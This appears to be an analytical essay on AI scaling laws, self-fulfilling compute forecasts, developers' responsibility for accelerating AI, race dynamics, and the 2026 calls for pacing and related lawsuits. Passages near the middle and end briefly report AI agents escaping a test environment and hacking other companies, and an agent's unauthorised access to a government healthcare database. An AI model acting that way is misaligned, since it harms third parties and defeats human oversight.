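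Hu and colleagues built a neural network to forecast task performance. It correctly ranked competing model designs 77 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for the usual S-shaped curves. Those curves also made errors about four times as large on model families not used to fit them, including one with a partly different architecture. A developer that changes its methods could therefore find that its old curve for predicting abilities from loss no longer works.

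Other evidence suggests a closer connection between loss and abilities. The 2026 study by Lourie, Cho and colleagues relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even if their size and design differ. This can be true even though results on individual tasks are unpredictable. Two models with a loss of 2.0 might have the same abilities, although nobody could have listed those abilities before training the first one. Loss would then largely determine what a model can do, but developers would still have to build the model to find out.

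We cannot tell from a smoothly falling loss when a model will be able to carry out a dangerous task. The trend therefore neither confirms a developer's forecast of that ability nor shows that the next model will be safe.

### A forecast can come true because people believe it

The conclusion that the trend adds little to developers' forecasts depends on what they are forecasting. So far the hypothesis has been about what a model with a certain amount of compute could do. A forecast that dangerous AI will actually exist also depends on whether anybody builds it:

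P(dangerous AI) = P(developers buy the compute) × P(a model with that compute is dangerous)

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that developers will buy the compute and a 40 percent chance that a model trained with it would be dangerous. The risk is then 20 percent. If developers buy the compute, the risk rises to 40 percent, even if they do so only because they believe in the scaling curve. The risk rises because the purchase is no longer uncertain. The chance that such a model would be dangerous is still 40 percent, since the purchase provides no evidence about that.

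Merton gave a similar example in 1948. Two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, so each answers the other's defensive moves with its own, and their growing stocks of weapons help to bring the war about. The arms race would be poor evidence that war had been inevitable from the start, but an excellent reason to expect one. Similarly, the sceptic's argument is an objection to using the compute trend to confirm what developers say about the abilities of larger models, but not to using it to estimate how soon those models will exist.

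### Independence, reliability and stability

Evidence can be useful even if it is not independent. It may be predictively reliable, meaning that forecasts based on it tend to come true under current conditions. It may also be stable, meaning that the relationship it describes still holds when policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas showed in 1976 that a model can be reliable without being stable, an argument called the Lucas critique.

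In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted that the large economic models of his day made good short-term forecasts, but denied that this was a reason to trust them to predict the effects of a new policy. The equations summarised decisions that people and companies had made with certain expectations about the future. A new policy would change those expectations, which would change the decisions and therefore the equations.

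His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which he analysed in terms of output. Suppose that companies produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each one partly mistakes general inflation for stronger demand for its own product:

extra output = 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If everyone expects 2 percent inflation and the actual rate varies between 1 and 3 percent, the data will show that each extra point of inflation reliably raises output by half a percent. A government might conclude that permanent inflation of 6 percent would raise output by 2 percent. But once people expect 6 percent, actual and expected inflation are equal and the gain disappears. The pattern was real, and forecasters were right to use it, but it broke down when the government tried to exploit it.

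Lucas noticed that successful forecasters refitted their equations frequently, made little use of data from before 1947, and adjusted the constants when recent forecasts had been too high or too low. These methods predicted the next few quarters well. An analyst who re-estimates the growth of AI compute every year can likewise stay close to the trend without learning what developers would do if a government limited the size of training runs.

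Developers' response to a limit on training would depend on how long they expected it to last. Lucas pointed out that when a government announces a temporary rise in income tax, people immediately spend a larger share of what they have left, because they expect their incomes to recover. Developers might likewise keep ordering chips and building data centres if they thought the limit would end within a year, but cancel the orders if they thought it was permanent. The old compute trend wouldn't help predict either result.

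A self-fulfilling trend can therefore be reliable without being independent or stable. Suppose every developer expects compute to grow fourfold a year and orders enough chips to keep up. An analyst who forecasts fourfold growth will be right year after year, and an electricity company could safely use the forecast to plan its power lines. But the analyst's success would not show that the developers had good reasons to expect fourfold growth, or that it would continue under new legislation.

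*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions which influence events can match the observed frequencies perfectly while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. For example, an influential analyst might give each of ten developers a 50 percent chance of doubling its compute. If lenders therefore treated them as equally good prospects and financed five at random, the forecast would have the right frequency but wouldn't help identify which five would grow.

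The carbon dioxide record is clearly more independent of expectations than the compute trend, since nobody burns fuel because they expect the concentration to rise. Forecasters can also predict the next year's average closely. But the upward trend in carbon dioxide is no more stable under a change of policy than the compute trend. If governments cut emissions sharply enough, the concentration will stop following its past trend.

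The physical process that connects emissions to concentration remains stable. Oceans and plants respond to a new law only after it has affected emissions. A scaling law is similarly stable. A limit on compute would not change the loss that a given method reaches with a given amount of compute, although it would encourage developers to look for more efficient methods.

| Evidence | Independent of belief in it | Reliable so far | Stable when policy changes |
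|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide trend | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute trend | Partly | Yes, though the rate varies | No |
| Scaling law | Mostly, apart from repairs and unpublished failures | Yes for loss, often not for abilities | Yes, for a given method |

The decision determines which of these qualities matters most. A hospital preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks needs a reliable forecast of what attackers will be able to use next year, regardless of why they will have it. Someone deciding whether to believe a developer's warnings needs independent evidence, such as tests for dangerous abilities run by people outside the company. Legislators considering a limit on training need to know what would happen with and without it. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind, which estimate how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.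 They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

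## Whether the trend is evidence of deliberate acceleration

The sceptic discounts the compute trend because developers' own expectations help to sustain it. A critic of the developers can use the same fact against them, since people who sustain a trend by acting on a forecast presumably know what they are doing:

1. Developers knew roughly what more compute would buy.
2. They bought it to get that result.
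3. They could have gone more slowly.
4. They believed that more capable AI would be more dangerous.
5. So they deliberately accelerated something they thought was dangerous.

Acceleration is deliberate if the people responsible know they are speeding things up, intend to, and could go slower. A drug company that speeds up its vaccine trials meets all three conditions, and most people would approve. Saying that AI developers accelerated progress deliberately is therefore an accusation only if it includes the claim that they expected danger.

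### What developers knew, wanted and feared

The evidence that developers knew what to expect is strongest for loss, which they have repeatedly forecast before training a model. They knew much less about which abilities a lower loss would bring. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities. Glenn Lockwood, who quotes the passage on his website, comments that scaling laws are smooth overall but jagged in detail. He compares this reading to the way people reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would still hold. The jaggedness is a good reason to doubt precise forecasts of ability, but developers could still expect more compute to produce more capable models.

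The companies' purpose is also fairly clear, because they have told investors that they buy compute to improve their models. Compute that only serves existing customers improves AI indirectly, by earning money for the next model.

Critics can quote AI developers to show that they believe the technology is dangerous. Four advocacy groups collected such statements in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which began a lawsuit against five AI companies. In 2015 Sam Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Google DeepMind published a paper that called AGI plausible by 2030 and listed the permanent destruction of humanity among its possible harms.

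Some of these statements are weaker evidence than others. Altman added that there would be great companies in the meantime, so he may have been half joking. Mark Zuckerberg, whom the groups also quote, said only that superhuman AI raised important safety concerns. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, but it did so in a prospectus, where companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

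A warning from 2026 can't show what anyone believed when the scaling paper came out in 2020. But Altman's remark is older than the paper, and Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was working on the risks of AI as early as 2016.

Developers could have slowed down for a few weeks, because they have since done so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training in July 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the steps Anthropic announced in November. It postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models and began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. It also chose not to use a new frontier model for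 capability research during the first 14 days after training.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading despite this. Training compute has recently grown 4.17-fold a year, so a developer that delays by six weeks forgoes an increase of about 18 percent. A leading company can evidently withstand that. It is much less certain that it could withstand a two-year delay, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

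### Intention, foresight and recklessness

Developers can act deliberately without intending every result of their actions. People intend a result if it is their goal or a means to it, and merely foresee it if they expect it but don't need it to reach their goal. One test is whether they would think their plan had failed if the result didn't happen. A dentist who drills a tooth may foresee pain, but would be glad if there were none.

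By this test, developers intend to make more capable models, because a training run that produced no improvement would have failed. They do not intend catastrophes or crime, since a model that could do everything except help criminals would be easier to sell. Faster progress by rivals is another side effect, which Amodei acknowledges when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

A reckless person knowingly takes a substantial risk of harm without a good enough reason, though they don't want the harm and may not expect it. A surgeon who performs an operation with a 20 percent chance of killing the patient is not reckless if the patient would otherwise almost certainly die. The surgeon also has the patient's consent, but nobody has asked most of the people AI might harm.

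A developer's estimate of the danger can't prove recklessness on its own. That also takes an estimate of what the danger would have been without the developer. A company might put the risk of disaster at 25 percent. If the risk would have been 30 percent without the company, its work has lowered the risk by five percentage points, but if it would have been 15 percent, the company has raised it by ten.

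In September, Amodei (2026) wrote of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "building it too fast is reckless" but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He believes Anthropic found a middle way. He and the critic disagree mainly about how fast is too fast, and about what would have happened if Anthropic had held back.

### Faster than what?

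Whether the trend counts as an acceleration also depends on the baseline. If compute starts at one unit and quadruples every year, it grows to 4, 16 and then 64 units. The yearly additions of 3, 12 and 48 units increase, but the growth rate is constant, so the line on a logarithmic chart is straight.

Steady growth can still be faster than it would have been without developers' decisions. On a fixed budget, compute would have grown only about 1.5-fold a year. That is an extreme baseline, since a company that gains customers every year would be unlikely to freeze its budget. A fairer baseline might let spending rise with revenue from existing products. The acceleration would then be smaller, but it probably wouldn't disappear.

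AI progress may recently have begun to accelerate in the stricter sense. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at building the next generation. If he is right, a chart of capability should bend upwards even on a logarithmic scale, even if compute keeps growing at its old rate. Developers would be responsible for this acceleration to the extent that they chose to let their models do the research. The voluntary 14-day wait suggests that they can choose not to, at least briefly.

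### What ExxonMobil's forecasts proved

Oil companies provide a precedent for using a company's own forecasts as evidence against it. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examines 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists. It compares the 16 projections of global temperature that the scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures recorded up to 2019.

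Between 63 and 83 percent of ExxonMobil's projections were accurate. They averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67 to 75 percent, where 100 percent is perfect, so their errors were roughly a quarter to a third as large as those of the no-warming forecast.

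The researchers tested the projections in two ways. They compared projected and observed temperatures over time, which tests the scientists' assumptions about future emissions as well as their climate models. They also compared the warming for a given change in radiative forcing, a measure of how much greenhouse gases and other factors disturb the Earth's energy balance. A climate model can accurately predict the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide even if its users are wrong about how much people will emit. The first test is like checking a capability trend, and the second is like checking a scaling law.

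ExxonMobil publicly exaggerated the uncertainty about global warming and disparaged climate models, although its own scientists' models worked well. Those models' projections proved that the company knew about the harm it was casting doubt on. But they were no evidence that it wanted warming, because warming was a side effect, and ExxonMobil would have earned just as much from petrol that did not cause it.

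A scaling law predicts the improvement a developer is paying for, so it is much better evidence of purpose than ExxonMobil's climate forecasts, but worse evidence that the developer knew about harm. ExxonMobil's scientists could calculate the harm in degrees per decade, whereas a developer can't work out from a forecast loss of 2.25 how many cyberattacks to expect. The evidence that developers foresaw danger has to come from their tests and public statements. Amodei's 25 percent is a personal judgment, and he has no record of similar forecasts to check it against.

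AI leaders have also publicised their fears, whereas ExxonMobil contradicted its own scientists. The AI leaders' statements help prove what they believed, but also weaken any accusation that they hid it. A warning doesn't excuse a company that creates the danger anyway, but it gives governments and the public a chance to respond.

### The race objection

The critic's argument is weakest where it assumes that developers could have gone more slowly, because no single company sets the trend. If one stopped, its customers, investors and researchers could move to its rivals, which would soon build the same models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Chip makers were in much the same position when each had to keep up with Moore's law because it expected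 its rivals to.

This objection holds for each developer separately but not for all of them together. Suppose five developers are on course to reach a dangerous level of capability in 2030. If any one of them left the race, the other four would take over its customers and reach that level only two months late. If all five slowed down, they would reach it five years late. Each can truthfully say that it brought the danger forward by only two months. Those contributions add up to ten months, but together the developers brought the danger forward by five years.

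Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, questions whether developers are in such a race at all. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, starts with a simple arms race between two players. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed, which costs both players ten units. These are the average results for one player:

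| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by matching the other's choice. Both would be better off if both held back, and neither would gain by breaking an agreement to do so. If the risk of destruction is low enough, the game becomes an ordinary arms race again. If p is that risk, a player who builds alone gets 9 − 20p on average, so building alone is worthwhile only when p is below 45 percent, as it is at Amodei's figure of 25 percent.

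But with these numbers, the destruction of everything is no worse than losing the race. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 8 percent. At a 25 percent risk, each player should then build if the other builds and hold back otherwise. A developer in that position has a good reason to keep building while its rivals do, but it has an equally good reason to seek an agreement, so it can't use the race as an excuse for not trying to reach one.

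A developer may even do better by concentrating on safety and losing the race. One of Grace's models assumes that a developer's safety work makes its rival's AI safer too, but only half as much as its own. It also assumes that the rival spends nothing on safety and that unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom. In this model, a developer that works only on safety has no chance of finishing first, but it still does better than by racing because its work makes the rival's AI safer. Grace considers her models flawed and concludes only that the case for racing is much less obvious than people assume.

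She also cites technologies that people slowed down on purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Countries have largely avoided human cloning and genetic manipulation without any explicit agreement among them. Even where nobody tries to slow a technology, commercial pressure can be surprisingly weak. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

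These examples show that people can refuse a valuable technology, but in several, a regulator or a strong moral taboo was already in place. AI had neither when companies began to scale it up. By 2026 the leading developers also had enormous revenues to lose, so the commercial pressure is now much greater than when Grace wrote.

Grace also asks who "we" are when people say we would be overtaken. They usually mean one company or one country, but governments, investors, researchers and chip makers can all affect the pace. She adds that if only fear of China stops the United States from limiting AI, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to agree. The race objection is therefore a better defence of a single developer than of the industry or the governments that could regulate it.

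### The scaling authors who founded Anthropic

Several of Anthropic's founders, including Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Amodei, co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper. They knew how models would improve with more compute and worried about the danger, yet they founded a company that trains some of the most capable models in the world.

Amodei explains that he always thought the chance of disaster from AI depended on how people built it, so a careful company could reduce the risk from everyone's models. Anthropic would develop safety methods that others could copy, and it would adopt responsible practices that would attract the best staff. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

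The strategy works better for a leading company, which has more influence, but staying in the lead also speeds up the field. By the earlier test, Anthropic intends to build leading models, since they are its means of influencing others. Speeding up the field is a side effect that Amodei foresees and regrets. He argues that Anthropic has still reduced overall risk compared with a world without the company, which is the right comparison for judging recklessness.

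Unfortunately, nobody can observe that world. Suppose the risk without Anthropic would be 25 percent. If its example makes other companies one-fifth safer but the faster race makes disaster a quarter more likely, the result is:

25 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 25 percent

The benefit and the harm cancel out exactly, so a small change to either number would make Anthropic's net effect beneficial or harmful. Amodei's evidence about recruitment supports the claim that other companies copy some practices, but it doesn't show how much safer those practices make their models or how much Anthropic's products have sped up its rivals.

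Critics also point to what Anthropic gains. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a dangerous race but notes that Anthropic is winning it. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company with sincere fears can still judge its own conduct poorly, especially when the strategy it believes in also makes it rich. Grace raised a more basic objection in 2022, arguing that a win by the more safety-minded team is futile if that team doesn't know how to make its AI safe enough.

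Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment would be easier to assess if he had specified which test results would change his mind. He also rejected earlier calls for a pause, arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak for useful safety research and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about the research value of a pause, but a pause in 2023 could also have given governments more time to write laws.

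### Developers ask for a slower pace

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its signatories included Kaplan and Amodei, as well as senior scientists from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI also supported developing such tools, because it thought the world might one day need them.

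Amodei went further in the autumn. His September essay called for a slower pace, and its sequel, published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises the law's main parts as risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a waiting period before a much stronger model may be used to help build the next one, and limits on the capabilities of models that lack matching safety measures. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control.

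Amodei wants the legal waiting period to last 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's voluntary one lasts only 14. We would expect this difference if the race objection is right, since a company can accept a longer delay when its rivals have to wait too. Competitive pressure would be a much less convincing excuse if Anthropic opposed a binding rule. Amodei wants to slow the race, but he still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

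David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argues that testing and audits have fixed costs. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice a $20 million bill, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million could not pay it. He adds that such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

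The start-up in this example would be exempt, however, if the law applied only to companies near the frontier, as Amodei proposes. A subtler form of capture is still possible among the large companies, because a waiting period that delays all of them equally makes it harder for the others to overtake the leader, which may well be Anthropic. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also worries about company influence. He wants the government to regulate AI but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. People might need a rule for their safety even if a company would profit from it, so legislators should get advice on it from people with nothing to gain.

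### Two lawsuits that pull in opposite directions

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The case relies on California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits identify five such practices, including the development of AGI and of AI that improves itself. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

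The nonprofits use the leaders' warnings to argue that the companies know the danger and know they can't reliably control their systems. They answer the race objection by complaining that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable" (quoted in Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This is a fair reply to a company that presents the trend as beyond anyone's control, but it is less effective against one that accepts responsibility and says it can't slow the others.

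The warnings may prove that a company knew of a general danger without proving that its next model would cause harm. The nonprofits therefore also cite incidents, such as an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Using the warnings in court could also leave the public less informed, because if a leader's estimate of 25 percent becomes evidence against the company, its lawyers may advise the next leader to keep quiet.

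Another lawsuit shows why the companies might hesitate to slow down together. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a September case accusing the companies of illegally agreeing to a slowdown that reduced the value of customers' subscriptions. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to offer customers less. Amodei also writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The September plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

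### What deliberateness shows about risk

A developer's motives do not change what its model can do. If two companies train identical models, one to make money and the other to make AI safer, the models are equally dangerous until the companies use or restrict them differently. Proof that developers chose the compute trend therefore does not show that the next model on it will be harmful.

AI company leaders' belief that their models are dangerous is some evidence of danger, because they see test results that outsiders do not. But they could also issue warnings for other reasons, such as to make their products sound powerful. Their sacrifices are better evidence of what they believe. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company's leaders believe their models are dangerous. If believers would publish a warning 80 percent of the time and others 40 percent, a warning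 raises the observer's estimate to 67 percent. If believers would pause new releases 60 percent of the time and others 10 percent, a pause raises it from 50 to 86 percent. Anthropic's decision to delay training and releases is therefore better evidence of its leaders' fears than an essay is, although they could still be wrong about the danger.

Knowing whether the trend is deliberate is more useful for working out who could slow it. A few companies make most of the decisions to train leading AI models, whereas carbon dioxide comes from billions of vehicles, buildings and factories, so the compute trend should be easier to control than emissions. But carbon dioxide is only a by-product, while capability is part of what AI developers set out to make, and slowing the trend could mean giving some of it up. Any substitute with the same capability would also carry whatever danger comes from that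 capability.

One company can slow its own work, but competition from its rivals will limit how long it is willing to wait. The companies could do much more together if competition law allowed it. A government can bind all the companies in its country, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws, only a voluntary agreement the companies had signed at the White House. The Democrats, who want more regulation, won back control of Congress in November.

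American law could slow American developers for a while without putting China ahead. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a longer delay would require an agreement with China or a way to slow its developers too.
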